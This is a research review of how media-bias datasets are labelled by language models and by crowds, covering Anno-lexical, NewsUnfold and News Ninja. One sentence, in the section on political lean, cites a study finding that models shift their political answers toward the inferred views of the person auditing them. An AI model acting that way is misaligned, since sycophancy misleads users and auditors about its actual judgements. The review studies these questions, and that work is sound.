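The researchers began with articles from outlets that both AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, another rating company, place on a scale from left to right. They converted the two scales into five political groups and kept only the articles on which the companies agreed. They then split these articles into about 400,000 sentences.

A random sample would have contained mostly neutral sentences, so the team ran their earlier detector, MAGPIE, over the collection. They then drew the same number of sentences from each political group, half of which MAGPIE had flagged as biased. This left 64,712 sentences.

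To choose the annotators, the team tested 13 models on BABE's training sentences. GPT-4 scored highest, with an MCC of 0.753 in the setting they later used, but they rejected it because of its cost. They chose Zephyr 7B (0.627), OpenChat 3.5 (0.622) and Llama 2 13B (0.613), three small models from 2023 that anyone can download.

For each news sentence, a program selected up to eight of the most similar sentences from a pool of 100 BABE sentences. The prompt included these examples, their human labels and a short explanation of each label written by GPT-4. The model then had to reason step by step and answer "biased" or "not biased". The published prompt doesn't define lexical bias, although Wessel and colleagues found that changing the definition can shift models' ratings considerably. The models therefore had to infer the concept from the examples.

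The majority vote of the three models became the label. The team then dropped sentences until each political group had as many biased as unbiased ones. MAGPIE had flagged exactly half of each group as biased, so the team would have had nothing to drop if the vote had always matched MAGPIE. They dropped 16,382 sentences, so the vote differed from MAGPIE on at least 8,191, or one in eight.

Some of the labels in the sample printed in the paper are doubtful. The models labelled a sentence biased for praising a hotel's "glorious afternoon teas", which is promotional but hardly the slant people worry about in news. They labelled another unbiased although it said a couple had been refused as foster parents for not supporting "transgender ideology", a term many editors would avoid. A few examples can't show how common such labels are, and the paper reports no human check of the final labels.

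### Model labels against human labels

The team fine-tuned two detectors from the same kind of RoBERTa model, one on Anno-lexical and one on BABE's human labels. They trained a third on a subset of Anno-lexical about as large as BABE's training set.

| Training labels | Sentences | BABE: precision, recall | BABE: MCC | BASIL: precision, recall | BASIL: MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (BABE) | 3,000 | 0.916, 0.772 | 0.678 | 0.169, 0.384 | 0.174 |
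| Models (Anno-lexical) | 34,000 | 0.875, 0.814 | 0.662 | 0.171, 0.502 | 0.205 |
| Models, equal size | 3,000 | 0.829, 0.859 | 0.638 | 0.136, 0.696 | 0.201 |

On BABE, the gap between 0.678 and 0.662 is too small to mean much, because each detector was trained only once and tested on 1,000 sentences. The detector trained on human labels also had the advantage that its training sentences came from the same collection as the test sentences.

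Neither detector was trained on BASIL, and the one trained on language model labels had the higher MCC on that dataset. It found more of the biased sentences at about the same precision, which is a real advantage because simply flagging more sentences usually lowers precision.

Horych and colleagues report that the difference on BASIL is statistically significant, but they used McNemar's test, which compares how many sentences each detector gets wrong. The published precision and recall imply that the detector trained on model labels made about 17 per cent more errors, and that nearly all the extra errors were false alarms. The test therefore doesn't confirm that this detector's higher MCC isn't due to chance.

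With training sets of equal size, the detector trained on human labels had a clearly higher MCC on BABE (0.678 against 0.638), while the one trained on model labels still did better on BASIL. Using eleven times as many model labels raised MCC by only 0.024 on BABE and 0.004 on BASIL, though it increased the detector's precision on both.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the sentences differ too. Anno-lexical draws on 118 outlets and includes travel writing and product reviews, while BABE draws on far fewer outlets and covers only controversial topics. A cleaner test would train two detectors on BABE's sentences, one with the human labels and one with the models' labels. The team had already collected those model labels when they ranked the annotators.

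The detector beat the models that had labelled its training data. On BABE, the models' majority vote had an MCC of 0.639, and the best of the three scored 0.614. A detector can outperform its labellers if they mislabel some sentences at random, because training on many similar sentences partly averages those mistakes out. The detector also needs much less computing power to run, with about 130 million parameters (adjustable internal weights) against 27 billion for the three models together.

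Horych and colleagues also stress-tested both main detectors. Each score is the share of test sentences on which the detector behaved as it should.

| Test | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual sentences should count as unbiased | 0.951 | 0.964 |
| Inserting loaded words should change "unbiased" to "biased" | 0.413 | 0.664 |
| Changing a location should not change the label | 0.984 | 0.971 |
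| Replacing a name with a pronoun should not change the label | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| Swapping one minority for another should not change the label | 0.895 | 0.852 |

The two detectors differed most on the test that inserts words such as "shockingly" and "outrageous". The detector trained on human labels missed more than half of these sentences, a poor result for a program meant to find loaded words. The detector trained on model labels did worse on all three tests where the label should stay the same, but by little more than a percentage point on two of them. The gap of about four points on the test for minorities is more worrying, because it is plainly unfair for a verdict to depend on which group a sentence mentions.

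### What Anno-lexical inherits from BABE

Anno-lexical contains no labels copied from BABE, but the team relied on BABE at almost every step.

| Step | What BABE supplied |
|---|---|
| Sorting the 400,000 sentences | The labels for MAGPIE's final training |
| Choosing the annotators | The labels for ranking the 13 models |
| Prompting the annotators | The 100 example sentences and their labels |
| Testing the detector | 1,000 test sentences, and the training data for its rival |

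If BABE's students tended to overlook subtle bias, as *News Ninja* concluded, some of the 100 examples would carry the wrong label, along with a plausible reason written by GPT-4. A model that overlooked the same kind of bias would have ranked higher as an annotator. The detector could also repeat the mistake without lowering its score on BABE's test sentences. MAGPIE had a more limited role, because its classifications only determined which sentences the models were given.

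*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) makes the general point that a model used for labelling is an annotator, and its biases can pass to any model trained on its labels. In Anno-lexical, those biases can come from the labelling model's own training and from the human examples in its prompt.

It is hard to tell how much came from each. Llama 2 13B reached an MCC of only 0.238 against BABE's labels without examples, compared with 0.613 when the prompt included eight examples with explanations. Most of its agreement with BABE therefore depended on the examples. Zephyr reached 0.551 without examples and only 0.627 with them. Its general training may have given it a similar idea of bias, or its training data may have included BABE, which has been public since 2021. The team checked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for signs of prior exposure to BABE and found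 none, but reports no such check for the three models that wrote the labels.

The result on BASIL is somewhat reassuring, since a detector that had learned only patterns specific to BABE should not have beaten one trained on BABE itself. But the result is inconclusive, because both scores were very low and BASIL's annotators may also have missed some loaded wording.

If a developer trains a detector on Anno-lexical and tests it on BABE, the score will partly measure how well the three language models that labeled Anno-lexical reproduced BABE's standard. This is easy to overlook when reusing a dataset, and the developer may believe that the two are independent because they share few or no sentences.

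### Mistakes that voting cannot remove

Horych and colleagues used a majority vote to reduce the effect of any single model's quirks on the labels. The published scores imply that the three models labelled 79, 80 and 81 per cent of BABE's test sentences correctly. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been correct for about 89 per cent of the sentences. It was correct for about 82 per cent, so it improved on the best model by roughly one percentage point instead of eight.

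The models must therefore have disagreed with BABE's labels on many of the same sentences. In some of these cases, BABE's label may be wrong and all three models right, but there are good reasons to expect shared mistakes too. Zephyr and OpenChat are both fine-tuned from Mistral 7B, and together they can outvote Llama 2. All three models also received the same examples and explanations.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of adding more models. It applies to the average of *m* ratings, but the logic is the same for votes:

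$$\text{MSE} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{V(1-\gamma)}{m}$$

Here *MSE* is the expected squared error of the average, *μ* is the average error that the models share, *V* is the variance of a single model's error around *μ*, and *γ* is the correlation between the errors of two models. Only the last term shrinks as *m* grows, so adding models does not reduce *μ*. If *γ* is 0.6, using three models instead of one reduces the variable part of the error by 27 per cent, and adding more models can reduce it by at most 40 per cent. Three models with independent errors would reduce it by 67 per cent.

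Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much the errors of more than 350 models overlap. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more between models with the same developer or underlying design, and between more accurate models. Better models than the annotators of 2023 should make fewer mistakes, but voting may remove a smaller share of them.

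A vote can even be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

The errors also affect detectors trained on the votes. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) added text labelled by four language models to a hate-speech classifier's training data. With majority-vote labels, the classifier's F1 rose by 6.6 points on Spanish but fell by 7.1 points on German, partly because the models had made the same errors on German text. A method that learned from human labels which models to trust on which kinds of text gave better results overall. *Dependence-Aware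 Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) instead estimates how strongly models' votes depend on each other, which improved on ordinary voting methods in three practical tasks.

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small models on tweets, including a Zephyr model like the one that labelled Anno-lexical.

| | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
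|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets labelled as opposing abortion (67.5% according to people) | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Hateful tweets missed | 31.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Other tweets wrongly labelled hateful | 23.9% | 60.4% | 53.3% |

On abortion, all three models mistook many opinions for neutral statements, so a majority vote wouldn't correct the error. On hate speech they erred in different directions, but a vote would still go wrong because Mistral and Qwen would usually outvote Zephyr. A model that reads strong opinions in tweets about abortion as neutral could well do the same with slanted reporting, although tweets aren't news sentences.

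### Political lean

If a language model labeled left-wing wording as neutral and right-wing wording as slanted, a detector trained on those labels would learn to do the same. Horych and colleagues tried to prevent this by balancing the political groups, but the labels could still be wrong more often for one group than for another.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 sentences from left-wing outlets and 1,000 from right-wing ones, with 400 biased sentences in each group. The models miss 100 of the biased sentences on the left and wrongly flag 100 fair ones on the right. Balancing the labels within each group leaves 300 sentences labeled biased and 300 labeled unbiased on the left, and 500 of each on the right. But a fifth of the "biased" labels on the right are still wrong, as are about a seventh of the "unbiased" labels on the left.

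*Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of such a lean. Lin, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to classify news articles as left, centre or right. In one collection, it labelled 60.5 per cent of the left-leaning articles as centrist, about six points more than for right-leaning articles. They took this as a sign that the model had a left-leaning viewpoint, although an unbiased classifier would produce the same gap if the left-leaning articles happened to be milder. The direction also varied by topic and reversed for coverage of the Trump administration.

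Mistral 7B, which Zephyr and OpenChat are based on, leaned to the right in the same study, so we shouldn't assume that Anno-lexical's annotators leaned left. When Lin and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-3.5 to be unbiased, the gap fell from six points to one, but it also recognised fewer of the politically slanted articles, 7 per cent instead of 15.

Newer models have a different main weakness. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12,000 articles divided equally between left, right and center. Most of the models chose "center" far too often. The best was right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Llama 3.1 tended to place articles further right than their reference labels, which the researchers read as a left-wing lean. Most of the commercial models largely agreed with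 each other, so a vote among them would probably still have chosen "center" too often.

Language models still show a partisan lean, though. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that models rated text about right-wing politicians as more negative in tone than text about left-wing and centrist politicians, and that this difference was greater in larger models. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models rated left-leaning outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. Anno-lexical's prompt didn't include the outlet's name, which should have prevented bias based on the outlet but not bias based on the politician.

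Political questionnaires are a poor substitute for testing the labels themselves. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested each of eight models on 300 variations of a questionnaire. Most models scored as left-leaning and libertarian on average, but the result depended heavily on the instructions, the language and the answer format. Telling a model to adopt a political persona changed its hate-speech labels only modestly. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models' answers moved to the right when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, so part of the measured lean may come from models fitting their answers to the questioner.

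None of these studies measured whether models flag loaded wording more readily when it comes from one political side. Swapping the names of parties or politicians in the sentences would show this, but the stress tests of the Anno-lexical detector swapped only places and minorities.

### The case for model labels

People who label sentences have political leanings and shared blind spots too, and they cost much more. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT's labels were about 25 percentage points more accurate than those of crowd workers, at a thirtieth of the cost. Models can also label more text. No team has had people label bias in anywhere near 48,000 news sentences from 118 outlets. A model also applies the same prompt to every sentence, and other researchers can read and rerun that prompt.

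Because labelling with a model is cheap, a team can also test some of the objections by relabelling everything with different examples or another model. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) measured partisanship with GPT-4o, then repeated the work with Grok, Gemini, Llama 4 and DeepSeek. These models differ in political lean, but all of them matched human labels about as well as GPT-4o did, and the main findings held with each. Repeating the work with each model addresses the charge of bias better than a majority vote, which hides the differences between models, but it still can't reveal a mistake that all five make.

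Finding that kind of mistake requires human labels. In *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, Hoxha and Qirici (2026) used a model to label the tone of 8,358 Albanian news articles. No human labels existed for these articles, so they could compare the model's labels only with those of another automatic system. The two systems agreed on 59 per cent of the articles both had labelled, but this figure doesn't show which was right when they differed. For a language with few other resources, such labels may still be better than none.

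Even where human labels exist, matching totals do not show that a model labels accurately. In Kotte's test, Zephyr labelled 43.0 per cent of the tweets as hateful, the same share that people had found, but it missed almost a third of the hateful tweets and wrongly labelled about as many others as hateful. Kotte recommends checking a small human-labelled sample for missed cases and false alarms separately before labelling the rest.

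Better models would probably also help, since GPT-4 was well ahead of the three annotators on BABE. But newer models do not always come close to human judgement. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 sort headlines and posts about Israel and Palestine into seven categories of bias. Without guidelines, its agreement with the human labels was 0.338 (Cohen's kappa), compared with 0.65 to 0.68 among the human annotators. Agreement improved substantially when the prompt defined the categories. The models tested also confused a quoted speaker's view with the writer's, as detectors trained on BABE do.

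*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that, in election news, models without special training linked an article's tone to its ideology more strongly than people did. Fine-tuning one of them on human labels brought it closer to the human pattern, which suggests a compromise between human and model labelling. Horych and colleagues also conclude that people are still needed to supply examples and evaluate the model annotators. Anno-lexical lacks an independent check, which could be provided by having people label a few hundred of its sentences without having seen BABE's guidelines or the models' answers.

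## Readers who correct a detector's highlights: NewsUnfold

The detector trained on Anno-lexical learned from labels that no person had checked. An easy way to add a human check is to show a detector's output to people who are already reading the news and ask them if it is right. *NewsUnfold* (Hinterreiter, Wessel and colleagues, 2024) describes a news-reading website that does this.

Visitors to NewsUnfold choose an article to read, in which a detector trained on BABE has coloured sentences yellow for "biased" or grey for "not biased". In a panel beside the text, they can agree or disagree with the colour and type a reason. Sparkle icons mark sentences that have few votes or on which earlier readers disagreed. The researchers label sentences by majority vote and add the labels to the detector's training data.

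Hinterreiter and colleagues argue for reader feedback partly because it is cheaper. They estimate that one BABE label costs four to six euros (the students' pay alone comes to two or three), while readers are unpaid. A site that keeps adding articles would also keep its labels up to date, whereas BABE's articles end in June 2020. The team also argues that researchers will still need to find out what people perceive as biased, however good language models become at classifying text.

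### Testing the highlights on paid participants

The team first tried three versions of the feedback panel on 240 people from Prolific and analysed data from 206 of them. Nearly all of the others had said that their answers shouldn't be trusted; admitting this did not affect their pay. Everyone read one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, which together had 82 sentences.

One group saw the detector's colours on all sentences. A second group saw sentences in pairs, where the first was coloured and the second had only an outline and the question "What do you think?" The researchers hoped this format would reduce anchoring, in which a displayed label influences a person's own judgement. The third group saw no colours and answered the question for every sentence.

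| | Highlights | Pairs | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 71 | 66 | 69 |
| Average share of sentences judged | 93% | 81% | 87% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.229 | 0.220 | 0.200 |
| Average F1 against expert labels | 0.572 | 0.574 | 0.577 |

The differences in F1 were not significant. People judged significantly more sentences when they saw highlights than when they didn't, so the team chose highlights for the website. The team also calls highlights the most efficient design, but the evidence is unclear. The efficiency score for highlights in their table is ten times the control group's, which looks like a misprint, and they write both that highlights saved time and that highlights kept people on the page longer.

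Hinterreiter and colleagues concluded from the equal F1 scores that the paired design had not reduced anchoring. But F1 can't show whether there was anchoring to reduce, because it measures how well participants matched the experts, not how often they followed the detector. The experts called 40 of the 82 sentences biased, and the detector flagged 20. If 17 of those flags were right, the detector's F1 was 0.57, the same as the participants'. A participant who copied every colour would then have scored about as well as one who ignored them all. A better measure would be how often each group agreed with the detector, which the paper doesn't report.

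### A week with unpaid readers

The live test ran from 4 to 11 March 2023, with 12 articles on the site. The team advertised it on LinkedIn, Instagram and university noticeboards. Of 187 visitors, 158 read an article and 33 gave feedback. Most visitors were in Germany (61 per cent) or Japan (25 per cent), and only 6 per cent were in the United States, although the detector was trained on American news. The researchers didn't ask readers about their age, education or politics, because they thought a questionnaire might spoil the experience.

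The 33 readers cast 1,997 votes on 357 sentences. A spam filter removed two readers and their 47 votes, which left 1,950. A sentence needed at least five votes to get a label, and 316 had enough. Six apparently ended in a tie. The other 310 make up the NewsUnfold Dataset, or NUDA. Sentences received an average of 5.5 votes, so many of these labels would have changed if one or two readers had voted differently.

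The researchers report that NUDA's labels are more consistent than BABE's, closely match expert judgement and improve a detector.

### Did readers agree more than BABE's students?

NUDA's alpha is 0.504 and BABE's is 0.399, a difference the team presents as a 26 per cent increase in agreement. But the two figures come from different sentences, people and tasks. BABE's researchers hand-picked sentences from contentious coverage, and the students had to judge all of them without seeing the articles. NewsUnfold's readers saw whole articles, including routine sentences that are easy to agree on.

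They had also all seen the same suggested answer, which can raise alpha even when the answer is wrong. In the preliminary experiment, though, highlights raised alpha only from 0.20 to 0.23, so highlights alone probably don't explain an alpha of 0.50.

The freedom to skip sentences may matter more, because people who vote only when they feel sure will agree with each other more than people who have to judge everything. The paid participants who were shown highlights judged 93 per cent of the sentences they saw. The unpaid readers cast about 61 votes each, enough to cover only a sixth of the sentences on the site.

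Skipping can also produce the wrong label. In a survey of 13 visitors, one wrote that they gave feedback only when they disagreed with the detector. Suppose 100 people read a grey sentence and 90 of them think grey is right. If only 5 per cent of those 90 click "agree" and half of the other ten click "disagree", there will be about five votes on each side.

The team checked whether alpha was high only because they had collected so many votes. They drew 100 random samples of different sizes and found no link between a sample's size and its agreement. This rules out an unlikely explanation, since extra votes make alpha more precise but not higher. The published results also don't fit the description, because the fitted line stays near 0.05, while samples from data with an alpha of 0.504 should give values near 0.5.

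### Did the labels match expert judgement?

Experts labelled the same 310 sentences and agreed with NUDA on 282 of them, or 91 per cent. In 25 of the 28 disagreements, the experts called a sentence biased and NUDA did not. (The paper's description of the other three contradicts itself, but they were presumably false alarms.)

How good this result is depends on how many of the sentences the experts called biased, which the paper doesn't report. If they called half of them biased, as they did in the preliminary experiment, NUDA correctly labelled 84 per cent of the biased sentences. If they called a fifth biased, it correctly labelled 60 per cent.

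The paper also doesn't report how often the detector's original colours matched the experts on these sentences, so we can't tell how much the readers improved on them, though there is some reason to think they did. In the two preliminary articles, the detector flagged half as many sentences as the experts, so it could have agreed with them on at most 76 per cent of sentences. If it did about as badly on the live site, readers must have corrected many of its mistakes. For example, the detector missed the bias in a sentence that blamed Democrats' loss of support among Black voters on a "level of entitlement", and the readers overruled it.

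Hinterreiter and colleagues point out that BABE also tends to miss subtle bias, so the error could have passed from BABE to the NewsUnfold dataset. A detector trained on BABE will tend to colour subtle bias grey, and readers who trust the colour will leave it uncorrected. But people also overlook subtle bias without seeing colours first, as the players of News Ninja did.

Quotations caused most of the disagreement. Experts and readers differed on 17 of the 69 sentences that consisted mainly of direct quotes, or about a quarter, and on 11 of the others, or less than 5 per cent. In 15 of the 17 disputes over quotes, the experts called the sentence biased and most readers did not.

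Some of those readers may have been right. The researchers write that a biased quote doesn't necessarily make the reporting biased, so their experts may not have applied this principle consistently. Excluding the quotations, NUDA missed only ten biased sentences and its agreement with the experts was 95 per cent. The team suggests giving quotations a different colour on the site and perhaps leaving them out of the training data.

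### Did the new labels improve the detector?

A detector trained on both NUDA and BABE's 3,700 sentences reached an F1 of 0.824, compared with 0.804 for BABE alone. The NewsUnfold team call the gain small and think it probably comes from having more data. But more data may not explain even this small gain, since NUDA made the training data only 8 per cent larger, and an elevenfold increase in Anno-lexical's labels had helped a detector only slightly.

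One problem is the test data. The researchers write that they trained and evaluated the detector on the merged collection, using five-fold cross-validation, so about one in 13 test sentences must have come from NUDA. Those sentences may be easier for a detector to classify, because the people who labelled them had seen a similar detector's answers. If the detector scored 0.90 on NUDA's sentences and still 0.804 on BABE's, its overall score would be about 0.811 without any real improvement.

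The two scores may also come from different models. The BABE paper had reported the same 0.804 for a version of BERT, but the link for the new detector leads to a version of DA-RoBERTa, which had already scored 0.814 on BABE without NUDA. If the team reused the published figure, the change of model could explain half of the gain. Together, the two effects would bring the score to about 0.821.

A fairer test would be to train the same model with and without NUDA and score both versions on the same BABE sentences. A third version, trained with 310 extra sentences labelled by students, would show whether readers' labels are as useful as more expensive ones.

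### Organised readers and the spam filter

Hinterreiter and colleagues warn that a skewed readership, or a political group trying to shift the detector, could start a "self-enforcing loop". Votes favouring one side would train the detector to favour it too, and its highlights would then influence the next readers. The team is particularly concerned that this could harm minorities.

Such an attack would need few people. If 60 per cent of honest readers would call a sentence biased, a majority of five will label it biased 68 per cent of the time. If three attackers also vote "not biased", the sentence will be labelled biased only when all five honest readers vote "biased", which happens 8 per cent of the time. Another 26 per cent of cases end in a tie and produce no label. Readers on NewsUnfold voted anonymously and without accounts, so one person with three devices could perhaps have done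 this alone.

Annotators who work together can be especially damaging because many methods for combining crowd labels assume that annotators err independently, according to the survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024).

NewsUnfold's main protection was a spam filter by Raykar and Yu (2011), in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*. It gives each annotator a score:

$$S = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)^2$$

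Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of unbiased sentences that the annotator calls unbiased. Nobody knows the true labels, so the usual algorithm starts by treating the majority vote as the truth. It compares each annotator's labels with this estimate, uses the results to improve the estimate, and repeats both steps. A score near 0 indicates a spammer.

The readers in this table are invented. For the last reader, half of the biased sentences and half of the unbiased ones come from each political side.

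| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Calls 30% of sentences biased at random | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Never calls anything biased | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the wrong answer every time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest, but notices only obvious bias | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Judges one side carefully and clears everything from the other | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.16 |

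The filter works well against people who click at random or always give the same answer, but someone who deliberately reverses every answer gets a perfect score. Raykar and Yu intended this, because an algorithm that identifies such people can flip their answers back and use them. NewsUnfold used a simple majority vote, which would count the reversed answers without flipping them.

The last two rows are a bigger problem, because the filter can't distinguish a partisan from a cautious reader. It also wouldn't catch a reader who clicked "agree" on every colour, because that reader would score as well as the detector. And if attackers outnumber honest readers on many sentences, the algorithm starts by treating the attackers' labels as correct.

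The team seems to have removed the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of readers, which would be about two out of 33 even if nobody were spamming. The two removed readers had cast an average of 24 votes each, compared with 63 for those who stayed, and Raykar and Yu caution that scores are unreliable for people who have labelled only a few items.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three other filters on two datasets in which the spammers were known. Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of choosing at random. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed with the majority. Once the filters had removed more than about 5 per cent of annotators, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine annotators. NewsUnfold removed 6 per cent, so it had little room for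 a stricter filter of this kind.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend using other evidence as well, such as the time people spend on a task and their answers to test questions. Hinterreiter and colleagues plan to add quality-control tasks and possibly user accounts. They also suggest training on soft labels and having experts try to break the detector. Accounts would make it harder to vote twice but wouldn't stop a group of real people with a shared aim.

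### A game as another way to recruit annotators

News Ninja, a game with the same lead author, was tested in the last week of February 2023, just before NewsUnfold opened. Players start as interns at a news outlet, where a talking office plant teaches them about bias and grows as they progress. They tap the biased words in a sentence, then swipe right for "biased" or left for "not biased". They earn virtual money if their answer matches the accepted label. If a sentence has no label yet, they wait until five people have judged it and earn a larger reward if they matched the majority.

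| | NewsUnfold, live test | News Ninja |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 33 unpaid readers, mostly outside the US | 100 paid Americans |
| Training | Optional tutorial | Compulsory tutorial, then 20 sentences with feedback |
| When they saw a suggested label | Before judging the sentence | After judging it, if at all |
| Sentences labelled | 310 | 520 |
| Alpha | 0.504 | 0.44 on BABE's sentences, 0.40 on new ones |
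| Agreement with experts | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Disagreements where annotators missed bias | 25 of 28 | 95 of 105 |

NewsUnfold's higher agreement with experts doesn't show that its method is better than News Ninja's, because News Ninja's researchers had chosen more biased sentences than neutral ones. The experts called 59 per cent of those sentences biased, so players had more chances to miss bias.

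One advantage of the game is that players answer before they see the suggested label, so it can influence only their later answers. Counts published by Hinterreiter and colleagues allow a rough check on whether the feedback taught players to repeat BABE's mistakes. On the 61 sentences where the experts disagreed with BABE's label, the players' majority sided with BABE 32 times and with the experts 29 times. The players neither simply copied BABE nor reliably corrected it. The *News Ninja Dataset* (2024) lists all three labels for each sentence, so other researchers could examine which kinds of mistakes the players repeated.

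The full game has features that could make copying worse. In one mode, players see another player's annotations and agree or disagree with them, much as readers do on NewsUnfold. In another, two players earn rewards for giving the same answers. In their paper on the game, Hinterreiter and colleagues warn of groupthink and a "self-reinforcing loop", and they plan to reward people for taking part rather than for agreeing. They also want to replace BABE's labels in the lessons with material that experts have checked.

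It is unclear whether anyone would play for long without being paid. Some people who tried an early version found the annotation too much like work. The evidence that people will help unpaid is better for NewsUnfold. A fifth of its readers gave feedback for free, though this was over only one week and the invitations had explained the research.

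## Whether people follow the label a model shows them: annotation experiments and the feedback loop

NewsUnfold's readers saw the detector's colour-coded labels before they voted, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with them. Other researchers have tested more directly whether people follow a model's label, by showing its suggestion to some annotators and not to others. This matters most for a detector trained on its own readers' votes, because any label they copy from it becomes training data.

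### Labelling with and without a suggestion

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 crowd workers for *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* to label excerpts from community discussions in New York and Boston. The main test used 200 excerpts from New York conversations about COVID-19. Workers chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt in each version of the task, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

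One group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The suggestions appeared as a line of text, as the same line with a note that they came from an AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of the five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
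| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's average F1, taking the people's labels as correct | 0.47 | 0.79 (text suggestions) |

GPT-4's labels did not change, so its F1 rose only because the annotators' labels moved towards them. GPT-4 would therefore have scored much higher on a test set made by having people review its output than on one labelled by unaided annotators. Llama 3.1's F1 rose for the same reason, from 0.44 to 0.79, when annotators saw its suggestions.

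Suggestions can also change a study's conclusions. Without suggestions, the crowd found four excerpts in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data. It found 19 when given GPT-4's text suggestions, which made a rare motive look common.

People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on the test questions. They weren't faster either, although part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found the opposite on speed. Two annotators checked a model's labels for sentiment and emotion, then labelled without seeing any. Labelling without them took about 50 per cent longer and slightly lowered agreement, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. Two annotators are too few to settle the matter, but most teams would be tempted to show labels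 if it saved that much time.

Following a model's suggestion isn't always a mistake. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) had people and a model label what a text reveals about its speaker. The model recognised an Italian remark, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, which the annotators had missed. Schroeder's crowd workers had 20 labels to remember and must have missed some too, so part of their shift towards GPT-4's labels probably corrected omissions. A yes-or-no question about bias leaves less to forget, so the shift might be smaller there. Schroeder and colleagues note that experts may resist suggestions better than crowd workers.

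The effort of disagreeing also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. This task has right answers, so accepting a wrong figure was an error. People who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. A news site that accepts "agree" with one click but asks for a reason after "disagree" may therefore collect too much agreement, especially if most of its users like AI.

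### Why agreement and accuracy don't reveal copying

An invented example shows what copying does to a set of labels. A detector labels 1,000 sentences, half of them biased, and is right on 80 per cent of each kind. A reader judging alone is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the detector and of other readers. Five readers vote on each sentence. If each is right with probability *q*, the majority is right with probability

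$$P(q) = 10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5$$

For readers judging alone, *q* is 0.7 and *P* is 0.837. The vote therefore corrects about 84 per cent of the detector's 200 errors.

Now suppose each reader copies the displayed label 30 per cent of the time and otherwise judges alone. When the displayed label is wrong, a reader can be right only by judging alone, so *q* is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and *P* falls to 0.481. When the displayed label is right, *q* is 0.3 + 0.49, or 0.79, and *P* is 0.934.

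Alpha depends on the chance that two readers disagree, which is 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is 0.42 when readers judge alone. With copying, it is 0.33 where the display is right and 0.50 where it is wrong, or 0.365 on average. Half of all labels are "biased", so the disagreement expected by chance is 0.50. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.42/0.50 = 0.16 without copying and 1 − 0.365/0.50 = 0.27 with it.

| | Readers judge alone | Readers copy 30% of the time |
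|---|---|---|
| Detector's errors that the vote corrects | 167 of 200 | 96 of 200 |
| Detector's errors that survive | 33 | 104 |
| Right answers by the detector that the vote overturns | 130 | 53 |
| Accuracy of the final labels | 84% | 84% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Detector's apparent accuracy, judged by the final labels | 70% | 85% |

Accuracy hardly changes because copying the detector's label helps on the 800 sentences it got right and hurts on the 200 it got wrong. Agreement rises because the readers are now copying from the same detector. The final labels contain about as many errors as before, but the share of errors that match the detector's has risen from a fifth to two thirds. A team looking only at accuracy and agreement would probably miss this and conclude that showing the labels had improved the data.

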